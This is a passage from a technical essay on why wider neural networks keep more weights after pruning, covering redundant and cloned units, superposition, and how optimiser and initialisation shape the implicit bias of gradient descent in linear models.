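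The ResNet results contain another apparent mistake. The 0.5x and 1x rows have the same average density, 53.1%, and the same standard deviation, 4.4. The 2x prediction comes from the 1x networks, so it can be used to check the 1x row. The prediction of 26.4% implies a 1x average of about 52.8%, and its standard deviation implies a 1x standard deviation of about 4.6. For the other three sets, the same check matches the printed 1x values to within rounding. The 1x row is therefore probably a copy of the 0.5x row. If so, the printed average is off by about 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to matter.

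### Do small weights stay small?

Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations for the growth of the core. The first is that the starting weights fix the density in advance. At any width, the same proportion of random starting weights are relatively small. If training left most of those small weights small and unimportant, pruning would remove about the same share of weights from every network. The similar densities would then come from the starting weights, and training would have no tendency to use more of them.

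To test this, they compared the smallest 40% of each layer's weights before and after training. If the two sets were unrelated, 40% of 40%, or 16% of all weights, would belong to both. After comparing the measured overlaps with this figure, they concluded that starting weights could not explain the result for MLPs but might play a role in Conv-2 trained with Adam.

The overlaps that Schoots and colleagues report cannot be shares of all weights. Two sets that each contain 40% of the weights can share at most 40%, but the overlaps for Conv-2 go up to 59.6%. They printed the same values in the proceedings of ECAI 2024, a European conference on artificial intelligence, so the values are not a slip in an early draft.

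The values in the tables would be possible if they measured something else. They could be the overlap as a share of the initially small weights, for which chance is 40%. They could be intersection over union, which is the overlap divided by all the weights in either set, for which chance is 16/64, or 25%. Or they could be the share of initially small weights that did not stay small, for which chance is 60%.

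| Possible meaning of the printed values | Chance | MLPs | Conv-2 with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of initially small weights that stayed small | 40% | Below chance in every layer at every width | Above chance in the convolutional layers, below it in the last two layers |
| Intersection over union | 25% | Mixed at 0.1x, below chance at all other widths | Above chance except in the second fully connected layer |
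| Share of initially small weights that did not stay small | 60% | Far more weights stayed small than chance predicts | Convolutional layers close to chance, more weights than chance stayed small elsewhere |

Under either of the first two meanings, the conclusion about the wider MLPs still holds, because fewer small weights stayed small than expected by chance. The claim that overlap exceeds chance in all layers of Conv-2 is no longer correct, although overlap does exceed chance in the convolutional layers.

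The third meaning reverses the conclusion about MLPs, and there are reasons to take it seriously. The printed value for the first layer of the 5x MLPs is 3.1%. If that is the share of small weights that stayed small, training moved 97% of them out of the smallest 40%, whereas a random reshuffle would have moved only 60%. It is hard to see why gradient descent would make small weights in particular grow. If training adds mostly modest changes unrelated to the starting values, small weights should stay small at least as often as chance predicts.

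If 3.1% is instead the share of weights that did not stay small, then 97% did, as we would expect if the weights hardly moved. This reading also fits the steady fall in the printed value for the first layer, from 25.5% at 0.1x width to 3.1% at 5x, because each weight in a wider network typically has to change less to produce the same change in the output. The values for the convolutional layers of Conv-2, between 58% and 60% at every width, would then be close to the chance level of 60%, as if training had thoroughly reshuffled those weights.

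None of this proves that the tables show the complement of the overlap. But the measurement cannot count against the first explanation until someone repeats it, and that explanation may apply best to the MLPs.

The comparison of the two starting schemes bears on the same question. For a layer with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs, the He scheme draws weights uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, and the Glorot scheme between $-a$ and $a$, where

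$$b = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{in}}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{in}+n_{out}}}$$

Networks with He weights needed fewer epochs to train and had higher densities. The difference grew with width, but Schoots and colleagues judged it small enough to suggest that the starting weights do not cause high density.

The difference in density may grow because the two schemes' starting ranges move further apart as the network gets larger. In the first layer of the 0.1x MLP, the ranges are almost the same, ±0.086 for Glorot and ±0.087 for He. At 5x, the Glorot range has narrowed to ±0.051 while the He range has not changed. So the densities differ most where the starting weights differ most, which suggests that starting weights have some influence. The comparison cannot be used to measure how much of the density comes from random starting weights in general, because both schemes give every connection a random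 starting weight.

### Do wider networks compute something different?

The second explanation is that wide networks learn different functions from narrow ones, and that those functions need more weights. To compare functions, Schoots and colleagues made a list of 5,000 ones and zeros for each network, recording which validation images it classified correctly. They then plotted each list as a point on a plane using t-SNE, a method designed to place similar lists close together. They did this for ten sets of starting weights and one split of the data.

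The widest MLPs formed a cluster, while the narrowest were very different from one another. Schoots and colleagues conclude that a difference in function may contribute to the larger cores of wide MLPs. For Conv-2 with Adam, they compared only the three narrowest widths and found no clear pattern, so they tentatively ruled out this explanation there. They say both conclusions need more investigation.

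The method is crude, as they acknowledge. It records only whether an answer was right, not which wrong answer a network gave or how the scores for the ten classes compared. It also covers only images similar to the training data. Every MLP was right on more than 90% of the validation images, so any two agree on at least 80% of them, which leaves limited room for differences.

Even a clear difference in function would explain the size of the cores only if the wide networks' functions required more weights, which t-SNE cannot show. A more direct test would train narrow networks to imitate the wide ones, as in distillation, and then prune the imitators without retraining. If a narrow network could closely reproduce a wide network's function, that function would not need the larger core.

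### Do wider networks divide the work more cleanly?

The third explanation is about what individual units respond to. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic unit responds to only one. In a narrow network, several features may have to share a unit, while a wider network could have separate units for each feature. The wider network would then use more weights to do the same job.

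Schoots and colleagues relied on Park (2022) for this rather than measuring it in their own networks. In *Representations Learnt by SGD and Adaptive Learning Rules*, Park trained MLPs with one hidden layer on MNIST and measured the class selectivity and Hoyer sparsity of the units' activities. Class selectivity compares a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most with its average for the other classes. Hoyer sparsity is high when a few units account for most of the activity. It depends on the ratio of the sum of the absolute activities to the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of that ratio, divided by the number of units, is the participation ratio of the activities.

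Both properties were highest with Adagrad, lower with Adam and lowest with SGD. When Park increased the width from about 300 to about 600 units, both rose with Adagrad and Adam, but the results with SGD were mixed. Schoots and colleagues therefore think that a cleaner division of labour may play a role in Conv-2 with Adam, but they have less reason to expect it in the MLPs, which they trained with SGD.

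The evidence is weak because Park's networks had a different architecture from Conv-2 and learned an easier task. One comparison between the two studies also counts against the explanation. If more selective units needed more weights, Adagrad should produce larger cores than Adam, because its units were more selective. But in Conv-2, Adagrad's cores were smaller at every width. At 2x, their density was 29.5%, compared with 36.4% for Adam. The difference in stopping points could account for this, so it is only weak evidence against the explanation.

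Schoots and colleagues suggest measuring polysemanticity directly, using a broader notion of feature than the ten classes. They also suggest using ACDC, a method for finding the connections responsible for a behaviour, to trace the part of the network that handles each class. If wider networks separate the processing of different classes more cleanly, those parts should overlap less as width increases.

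### Other measurements of pruning and width

Schoots and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether their results hold for other architectures and tasks. They also propose replacing magnitude pruning with edge-popup, an algorithm that learns which weights to keep and might find smaller working subnetworks. Finding them only in the wide networks would be especially informative, because it would lower the growth exponent.

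An earlier study, *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), defined prunability as the smallest fraction of a network's parameters that can be kept without harming its loss on the training data. Across a large set of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, this fraction did not grow with network size. The result fits the densities in the later experiment, but it is consistent with both a constant density, where the fraction would stay the same, and a constant core, where it would shrink.

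More recent measurements cover a wider range of sizes. In *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, Fang and Serra (2026) wanted small networks to embed in optimisation problems, which become harder to solve with every extra neuron. They trained networks with two equally wide hidden layers to predict a firm's revenue from 16 inputs, such as its advertising spending, using 10,000 artificial examples. The widths ranged from 10 to 1,000 units, with ten sets of starting weights for each. They then removed between 10% and 90% of the weights, smallest first, and trained the rest further.

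The pruning rate that gave the most accurate predictions rose with width. At width 10, any pruning made the predictions worse. Moderate pruning helped slightly between widths 20 and 100, and aggressive pruning helped a lot from width 500 up, though the best rate never exceeded 80%. By Fang and Serra's formula for the number of weights, the most accurate network at width 10 kept all 270 weights, and the most accurate at width 1,000 kept at least 203,000 of about a million. The best wider networks therefore kept a smaller share of their weights but a larger number of them, as in the MLPs trained on MNIST.

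However, the two experiments measured different things. Fang and Serra looked for the pruning rate with the lowest error, and a network pruned beyond that rate may still work well. Unlike Schoots and colleagues, they also retrained the networks after pruning and used weight decay. The improvement from pruning also doesn't prove that the removed weights were useless or harmful, because only the pruned networks got the extra training. To test the growth exponent, someone would have to prune networks across the same range of widths without retraining and record the pruning rate at which each one fails.

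## What added units do in a wider network

An added unit in a wide network can be idle, copy what other units already compute, or respond to a feature of the data that a narrower network misses. One network can contain all three kinds. Pruning experiments measure how many weights the network needs, but they don't show what its extra units do. Deleting units can help distinguish the three kinds, as can a reconstruction test, in which researchers try to predict a whole layer's activity from a sample of its units.

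### What deletion and reconstruction should show

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds idle units and copies to trained ReLU networks without changing the output, much as in the padded and doubled networks. However, its idle units have random incoming weights, so they are active but don't affect the output.

Deleting copies, unlike deleting idle units, lowers the network's class scores. But if every original unit loses about the same share of its copies, the scores fall roughly in proportion and most predicted labels stay the same. Deleting a unit that detects a new feature removes information that the rest of the layer lacks.

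In the reconstruction test, we look for a linear formula that predicts every unit's activity from a random half of the layer. If each original unit has ten copies, the chance that the sample misses all ten is less than one in a thousand, so the formula can recover nearly the whole layer. If the added units are idle or detect new features, the formula predicts poorly, because units outside the sample respond to the input in ways that the sampled units do not.

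| Added units | Effect of deleting only the added units | Predicting the layer from a random half |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | None | Poor |
| Copies | Lower scores, mostly the same labels | Good if there are many copies |
| Detectors of new features | Errors where those features matter | Poor |

### How tolerance of deletion grows with width

Casper and colleagues (posted 2019, published 2021) measured deletion and redundancy in several kinds of trained network. They multiplied the width of every layer by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. On CIFAR-10 they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet56, a residual network. On ImageNet they trained ResNet18, a smaller residual network, and Inception-v3, another convolutional network. The two widest versions of Inception-v3 were too large for their hardware, so they also varied the width of a single layer in that network. Finally, they trained small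 MLPs on random inputs, with labels from a randomly initialised network a quarter as wide as the standard MLP.

For each kind of network they calculated a gain, which is the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means that the share of such units stays the same, as in untrained networks. Casper and colleagues report these ranges:

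| Networks | Gain in prunable units | Gain in redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3, ImageNet | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56, CIFAR-10, true or random labels | 1.97 to 2.69 | 2.21 to 2.59 |
| AlexNet, with and without explicit regularisation | 2.70 to 2.93 | 2.17 to 2.39 |
| AlexNet, three schemes for starting weights | 2.29 to 2.81 | 2.25 to 2.42 |
| MLPs, random inputs | 2.03 to 2.14 | 2.08 to 2.45 |

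Almost all the gains exceeded 2. Redundant units more than doubled even in networks that had memorised random labels, so their growth does not indicate that a network will do well on new images. Explicit regularisation made only a modest difference, whether through weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

Casper and colleagues found that the numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units grew with width in every network, although they less than doubled each time the width did. Their conclusion that wide networks are "not really that wide" is therefore too strongly worded. They mean that a narrower network could compute nearly the same function, because a growing share of the units is prunable or redundant. They also point out that the gain can be high even when widening adds few prunable units. For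 example, if 10 of a network's 100 units are prunable and doubling the width gives a gain of 3, the wider network has 30 prunable units and 170 others, so widening has added 20 prunable units and 80 non-prunable ones.

High gains also cannot continue forever. Over the four doublings from ¼ to 4 times the standard width, a gain of 3.15 multiplies the prunable share by about six. The share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 16% or less, and the gain must fall towards 2 as the share approaches its limit. Within the range tested, the results agree with the pruning experiment on MLPs, in which wider networks needed a larger number of weights but a smaller share of the total.

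### Are the prunable units idle?

Idle units alone could not produce gains well above 2. Suppose ten units each cast one vote, six for the right class and four for a wrong one. If we delete half of the units at random, the wrong class wins about 26% of the time. If we first add 90 idle units, then delete half of the layer and break ties with a coin flip, the wrong class wins about 27% of the time. But if we first replace each voting unit with ten copies, giving 60 votes to the right class and 40 to the wrong one, then delete half, the wrong class wins only about 2% of the time.

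Copies therefore raise the share of units that the layer can lose, while idle units barely change it. The measured gains suggest that many of the added units contribute to the computation, although Casper and colleagues describe prunable units as excess capacity. But tolerance of deletion does not show that the units are copies, because one hundred units that respond to different features would also reach the right answer 98% of the time if they voted 60 to 40.

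The ImageNet results look more like this last case. Prunable units more than tripled with each doubling of width, while redundant units only about doubled. If most added units had been copies, the share of redundant units should have risen too. More likely, wider networks spread the evidence for each label over many units with different activities. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Casper and colleagues counted units differently in the two measurements. In convolutional layers, they deleted single positions in a filter's output to test prunability but treated the whole filter as one unit when measuring redundancy.

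A better test would delete units in order of their contribution to the output, smallest first, and record the scores as well as the labels. The scores would stay constant through many deletions if many units were idle, but fall from the start if the units were copies. A reconstruction test on the deleted units could then distinguish copies from units with different activities.

Researchers can check a test for idle units on networks trained to imitate a smaller network, because they know how many units the task needs. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) does this with a network of 12 ReLU units trained to imitate one with four, and identifies idle units by their near-zero outgoing weights. That criterion misses the idle groups that Sareen and colleagues describe, in which added units have the same incoming weights and their outgoing weights sum to zero. Deleting one of these units changes the output,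 but deleting the whole group does not, so a thorough test must delete units together as well as one at a time.

### Glorot and He starting weights

Casper and colleagues found that the kind of surplus depended on the starting weights. They compared AlexNets trained without explicit regularisation from Glorot starting weights and from the larger He weights. With Glorot weights, wider networks tolerated random deletion much better than narrow ones, while the correlations between units in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly. With He weights, tolerance improved much less and the correlations rose much more. Greater width did not reduce accuracy in either case.

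The networks with more strongly correlated units were, perhaps surprisingly, less robust to deletion. This may be because some of the correlated units had large outgoing weights of opposite sign, so that their effects cancelled, as in the network Casper and colleagues constructed to be redundant but not prunable. Larger random starting weights could leave more of this cancellation in place after training. Casper and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by checking the signs of the outgoing weights within groups of correlated units.

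The effect of larger starting weights also depends on the task. In the MLPs with 10,000 inputs, Casper and colleagues found the most redundancy with the smallest starting weights, the reverse of what they saw in AlexNet. In the MLPs with ten inputs, the size of the starting weights made little difference.

### Copies whose noise averages out

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and wide residual networks to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then kept a random subset of the neurons in each network's last hidden layer, set the activity of the rest to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random subsets of each size.

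Above a certain subset size, the error approached its limit in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of neurons kept:

$$E(n) - E_\infty \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $E(n)$ is the test error with $n$ neurons, and $E_\infty$ is the error of an ensemble of 20 networks of the greatest width. Subsets with more neurons than the threshold performed about as well as full networks with the same number of neurons in the last layer. Doimo and colleagues call these subsets clones. The number of clones in the table is the width divided by the threshold.

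| Task | Width of last layer | Approximate threshold | Number of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | 50 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |

The thresholds are rough, and the appendix gives 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100.

A subset above the threshold also classified almost all the training images correctly, and a linear formula could predict the full layer's activity from that subset almost perfectly. The small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Below the threshold, the prediction errors were larger and correlated, because the subset lacked features that several other neurons shared.

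Together, these results point to copies whose noise averages out. If each of $n$ neurons carries a signal $s$ plus its own independent noise $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average is

$$\bar a = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i$$

The noise in the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many neurons halve it. This depends on the neurons' errors being uncorrelated, because averaging would not remove noise they shared. The square-root law would be weaker evidence on its own. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work on networks without weight decay that also relates test error to random variation in a network's output, but there the error fell in proportion to $1/W$, where $W$ is the width.

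A similar effect occurs in theoretical models where one network learns to imitate a smaller one. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), several units of the larger network can imitate the same unit of the smaller one, and a trainable output layer can combine them to reduce noise, so accuracy improves with width. If the output layer is fixed, the surplus units only add noise and accuracy gets worse.

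A clone is a group of neurons, and individual neurons need not have exact duplicates. Suppose each of 512 neurons responds to its own mixture of the same 12 underlying signals, plus a little noise. Almost any 100 of the neurons would be enough to predict the rest, although no two are alike. Doimo and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 activities do vary along about 12 dimensions. In such a layer, all 512 neurons contribute to the output despite this redundancy, and deleting most of them slightly lowers accuracy on new images.

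Doimo and colleagues also found that the rest of the network has to be wide. When they widened only the last layers of a narrow residual network, its test error hardly changed. When they widened everything except the last layer, which they fixed at 128 neurons, as few as 16 random neurons were enough to fit the training images.

### Copies, weight decay and the density results

Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks trained with weight decay until the training error reached zero. When they trained the wide residual network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the error of the subsets no longer followed the square-root law and the prediction errors stayed correlated. DenseNet40 gave the same result. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) lists weight decay and zero training error as necessary conditions for redundant representations,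 although the evidence on weight decay comes from these two architectures trained on CIFAR-10.

ImageNet illustrates the other condition. Even a residual network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer misclassified about 8% of the training images, and it showed no sign of clones. Half of its neurons reconstructed the rest less well than much smaller subsets did in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Clones also finish forming late in training. On CIFAR-10, the full network fitted all the training images at about epoch 160, and large subsets of its neurons did so over the next 20 epochs. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes a similar process in a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained with weight decay on four data points. The network fitted the data within about 450 epochs, while its neurons still pointed in scattered directions. Over tens of thousands more epochs, groups of neurons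 converged on shared directions and became scaled copies of one another.

The pruning experiment behind the hypothesis did not meet Doimo and colleagues' conditions, because none of its networks had weight decay and training of the MLPs stopped at a loss of 0.2, well above zero. Clones are therefore unlikely to explain its results, and might even produce the opposite result. If a wider layer contains more clones of the same size, one clone should be enough to keep most of the accuracy, so the number of neurons needed would stay about constant. Weight pruning might not reveal this, however, because it damages all the clones a little instead of removing whole ones.

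Looser forms of copying can arise without weight decay. In Casper and colleagues' unregularised AlexNets, the number of redundant units grew faster than width, although their measure allowed 5% of the variation in activity to go unexplained and they did not check whether that 5% was noise. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes small starting weights as another cause of copying. All neurons in a layer obey the same equation of motion, so if the equation has fewer stable end points than there are neurons, many neurons end at the same point. Casper and colleagues' MLPs with 10,000 inputs fit this account, since the smallest starting weights gave the most redundancy.

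Copies can also stop contributing to the output during training. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses several identical ReLU units that learn to imitate a single target unit. If the ratio of outgoing to incoming weight size is the same in every unit, they remain equal copies. If one unit starts with a higher ratio, it takes over the task and the outgoing weights of the others shrink to zero, even though the network computes the same function at the start in both cases. The incoming weights of the idle units do not shrink to zero, so a count of nonzero weights would overstate how much of the network is in use.

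The number of weights a network uses can vary even when a layer is full of exact copies. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 100 units each, with 10,000 weights between them, and we double the number of units in both by copying. Under the rule from *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, only the total weight from a unit's copies matters. The wider network uses 40,000 weights if each unit in the second layer takes input from both copies of every unit in the first, but 20,000 are enough if it takes input from only one. Every unit has the same activity in both cases, so tests on units cannot distinguish them, and explaining the density results also requires looking at the connections.

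### Does width give each feature its own neuron?

A wider network might also detect more features, or it might give separate neurons to features that previously shared one. Schoots and colleagues considered this second idea as an explanation of their density results. It comes from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the original version of the hypothesis, in which neurons respond to several features because width is limited.

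Several features can share a neuron even when the network has neurons to spare. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines a network with 16 neurons in its first layer that learned a logical task with eight clauses. Each clause could have had its own neuron, yet training produced neurons that responded to several clauses. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes an explanation by Lecomte and colleagues, who argue that random starting weights can by chance align several features with the same neuron, and that gradient descent then strengthens the overlap, even if the network has enough neurons to separate the features.

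Added width can also benefit features that continue to share neurons. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies a small model that compresses many features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then recovers them. Without superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features and ignores the rest, so added dimensions make room for new ones. With strong superposition, many more features than dimensions share the layer, and added width mainly reduces the interference between them. A simple calculation shows why. For two random directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 in a space of $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is

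$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot v)^2\big] = \frac{1}{m}$$

Doubling the number of dimensions halves the overlap between features. The added dimensions give the existing features more room, so they are neither idle nor copies, even though they need not carry new features. If the overlapping features vary independently, a random half of the layer would not be enough to reconstruct the rest. Such a layer would therefore fail the test for clones while using all of its width.

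The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that loss falls as $1/m$ in the strong-superposition model, and that openly available language models showed an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. It cautions that this similarity does not establish that interference causes the trend throughout these models. Measuring interference directly at different widths would be a better test.

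Direct evidence on the number of features per neuron is limited. Casper and colleagues generated images that strongly activate individual units in residual networks at ¼ and 4 times the standard width. They measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, on the assumption that smoother images are easier to interpret. Some layers differed between the narrow and wide networks, but neither width consistently produced smoother images. Smoothness is only a rough guide to the number of features, since a unit that responds to two simple patterns could still produce a smooth image.

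Widening a network also adds connections, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of having more neurons. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) controls for this by spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons, in tasks where the features are known and their interference can be measured. Applying the same control to image classifiers would help show whether features need more neurons, more weights or both.

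## How optimiser, starting weights and parameter mapping select a solution

Experiments on trained networks show which solutions training reached, but not why it reached those rather than others that fit the data equally well. In a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, we can often calculate which solution training will reach.

One training example with two features is enough to show how the choice happens. The features have strengths 1 and 0.5 and the target is 1, so a pair of weights fits if

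$$w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$$

Infinitely many pairs fit. For example, (1, 0) uses only the first feature, (0, 2) uses only the second, and (0.8, 0.4) uses both.

### Plain gradient descent

Let the residual $r = 1 - w_1 - 0.5\,w_2$ be the amount by which the output falls short of the target, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}r^2$. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta r$ to $w_1$ and $0.5\,\eta r$ to $w_2$. The second weight always changes half as much as the first, so weights that start at zero stay on the line $w_2 = 0.5\,w_1$. The only point on that line with zero residual is (0.8, 0.4).

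This pair also has the smallest L2 norm (ordinary length) of all the fitting pairs. Every other fitting pair is (0.8, 0.4) plus a nonzero multiple of (−0.5, 1). These two vectors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the addition always increases the length. The squared length is 0.8 for (0.8, 0.4), 1 for (1, 0) and 4 for (0, 2).

The argument works for any number of examples and features. The gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero never leave the span of those inputs. Any two solutions that fit the data give the same output on every training input, so their difference is at right angles to every one of those inputs. The solution inside the span is therefore the shortest one. SGD also stays in the span, because each step is a weighted sum of some of the inputs.

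If training starts somewhere else, it ends at the fitting solution nearest the start. From (0, −1), for example, it ends at (1.2, −0.4). From (1, 0), which already fits, it doesn't move, so even in this model gradient descent can end at a solution that uses only one feature.

### The same weights, written as squares

Now let $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$, and train $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead. The model can still produce every fitting pair without negative weights, but the parameter mapping has changed. The gradient for $u_i$ now contains the factor $2u_i$, so a parameter changes faster when it is already large. With infinitely small steps, a limit called gradient flow,

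$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2x_i r\,u_i, \qquad u_i(t) = a\,e^{2x_iR(t)}$$

where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ are the feature strengths, $a$ is the starting value of both parameters, and $R(t)$ is the residual added up over time. Squaring gives $w_1 = a^2e^{4R}$ and $w_2 = a^2e^{2R}$, and therefore

$$w_2 = a\sqrt{w_1}$$

With $a = 0.01$, both weights start at 0.0001. By the time the first weight has grown nearly 10,000-fold, to almost 1, the second has grown only 100-fold, to about 0.01. Training ends at (0.995, 0.010), a solution that in effect uses one feature.

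A large start in this model causes a complication. With $a = 10$, both weights start at 100 and have to shrink. The first shrinks faster, and training ends at about (0.04, 1.93), mostly on the weaker feature. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model that avoids this by writing each weight as a difference of squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. Every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at $a$, so the weights start at zero whatever the value of $a$. Since $v_i$ follows the same equation as $u_i$ with the opposite sign,

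$$w_i = a^2\left(e^{4x_iR} - e^{-4x_iR}\right) = 2a^2\sinh(4x_iR)$$

If $a$ is large, a tiny $R$ is enough to fit the target. For tiny values, $\sinh(z)$ is close to $z$, so the weights are proportional to the feature strengths and end at (0.8, 0.4), as in plain gradient descent. If $a$ is small, $R$ must be large, so the second exponential becomes negligible and $w_2$ again ends near $a\sqrt{w_1}$. Solving the equation for several starting values gives the results below, where the effective number of weights is twice the participation ratio.

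| Starting value a | Final weights | Effective number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995, 0.010 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.952, 0.097 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.829, 0.342 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.803, 0.394 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.800, 0.400 | 1.80 |

All five models fit the target exactly. Setting the second weight to zero without retraining lowers the output by 0.5% in the first model and by 20% in the last. A pruning test with a 5% tolerance would therefore count one weight as necessary in the first model and both in the last.

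The $a = 10$ end of the table is an example of the lazy regime, where $u_1$ moves only from 10 to about 10.02, while the $a = 0.01$ end is an example of the feature-learning regime, where $u_1$ grows about 100-fold. Woodworth and colleagues call these the kernel and rich regimes. They show that the scale of the starting weights controls the transition between them in a family of linear networks of any depth, and they found a similar transition in experiments with non-linear networks.

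### The penalty behind each path

In the difference-of-squares model, $u_iv_i$ stays equal to $a^2$ throughout training. This lets us write the speed of each weight in terms of the weight itself:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 4\sqrt{w_i^2 + 4a^4}\;x_i r$$

In plain gradient descent the speed is $x_i r$. If $a$ is large, the extra factor is nearly constant, so the weights keep the ratio they have in plain gradient descent. If $a$ is small, the factor is nearly proportional to the size of the weight once the weight has started to grow, so early gaps between weights widen.

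Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, describe how to turn such a speed into a penalty. We look for a function $q$ whose second derivative is one divided by the extra factor. The slope $q'(w_i)$ then changes at the rate $x_ir$, so if it starts at zero it ends at $x_iR$. In the two-feature example, the slope for the second weight is therefore half the slope for the first, which is exactly the condition for minimising $q(w_1) + q(w_2)$ among all fitting pairs. For plain gradient descent, $q(w) = \frac{1}{2}w^2$. For the difference of squares,

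$$q(w) = \frac{1}{4}\int_0^w \operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2a^2}\right)dz$$

This is close to a multiple of $w^2$ when $a$ is large and approaches a multiple of $|w|$ as $a$ shrinks towards zero. In that limit, training therefore minimises the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for (1, 0), 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4) and 2 for (0, 2).

Both models are cases of mirror descent. Each step of mirror descent balances lowering the loss against staying close to the current weights, with distance measured by a chosen function (*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, 2023). Gradient descent uses ordinary L2 distance. Azulay and colleagues credit *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) with the general result that mirror descent with infinitely small steps ends at the fitting solution nearest the start, as measured by that function.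 Real training takes finite steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) treats gradient descent on the factors of each weight as a perturbed form of mirror descent on the weights, and recovers exact mirror descent as the step size goes to zero.

### How small a start has to be

The example makes concentration look easy because one feature is twice as strong as the other. If the strengths are 1 and $s$, the squared model gives

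$$w_2 = a^{2(1-s)}\,w_1^{\,s}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $a = 0.01$, training ends at about (0.73, 0.30), which still uses both features. Reducing the second weight to 0.01 would require a starting value of about $10^{-10}$.

General guarantees can be even stricter. In *Non-negative Least Squares via Overparametrization*, Chou, Maly and Verdun (2022) analyse weights written as products of $L$ equal factors and derive how small a start guarantees that the L1 norm ends within a chosen distance of its minimum. For the original two-feature example and a distance of 0.01, their bound requires a start below about $3 \times 10^{-38}$ with two factors, but only below 0.002 with three. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since the formula $w_2 = a\sqrt{w_1}$ shows that 0.02 is already small enough with two factors.

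If the features are exact copies, $s = 1$ and a small start doesn't concentrate the solution. Both weights grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If $u_1$ starts at 0.01 and $u_2$ at 0.02, the weights end at (0.2, 0.8), and the split would be the same if both starting values were a million times smaller. Every split between non-negative weights has the same L1 norm, so the L1 penalty doesn't favour any of them. Plain gradient descent from zero would end at (0.5, 0.5). This matters for the earlier comparison of padded and doubled networks, which also involves a choice between ways of dividing work among copies.

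Unequal starting values can also change which feature wins. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, study diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, one per layer. If the last layer starts at zero and the others start small, a network with three layers minimises a weighted L1 norm:

$$\frac{|w_1|}{\eta_1} + \frac{|w_2|}{\eta_2}$$

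where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the relative starting sizes of the two chains. In the two-feature example, the penalty is $1/\eta_1$ for (1, 0) and $2/\eta_2$ for (0, 2). The weaker feature therefore wins if its chain starts more than twice as large. The solution is concentrated either way, but the starting weights decide where.

### Balance between layers

The relative size of the layers' starting weights also affects which solution training reaches. Azulay and colleagues call this the shape of the initialisation, as opposed to its scale. They analyse a two-layer diagonal network in which each weight is a product $u_iv_i$ minus the product of a second pair that starts at the same values. If all the starting values are 0.1 in the two-feature example, training ends at (0.952, 0.097). If the first layer starts at 0.01 and the second at 1, each product still starts at 0.01, but training ends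 at about (0.811, 0.379), close to the L2 solution. This happens because a larger sum $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ puts the network closer to the lazy regime, and one large layer is enough to make the sum large.

Azulay and colleagues tested this on a regression problem with 100 examples and 1,000 features, of which only five were useful. Minimising the L1 norm can solve such a problem with far fewer examples than minimising the L2 norm. Networks with small, balanced starting weights had low test error. The error rose as the layers became more unequal, even when the starting weights were very small. They note that Glorot initialisation is roughly balanced by construction. Balance is therefore one way the choice between standard schemes, such as the Glorot and He weights in the pruning experiments, could affect how concentrated a solution is.

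### Changing the optimiser

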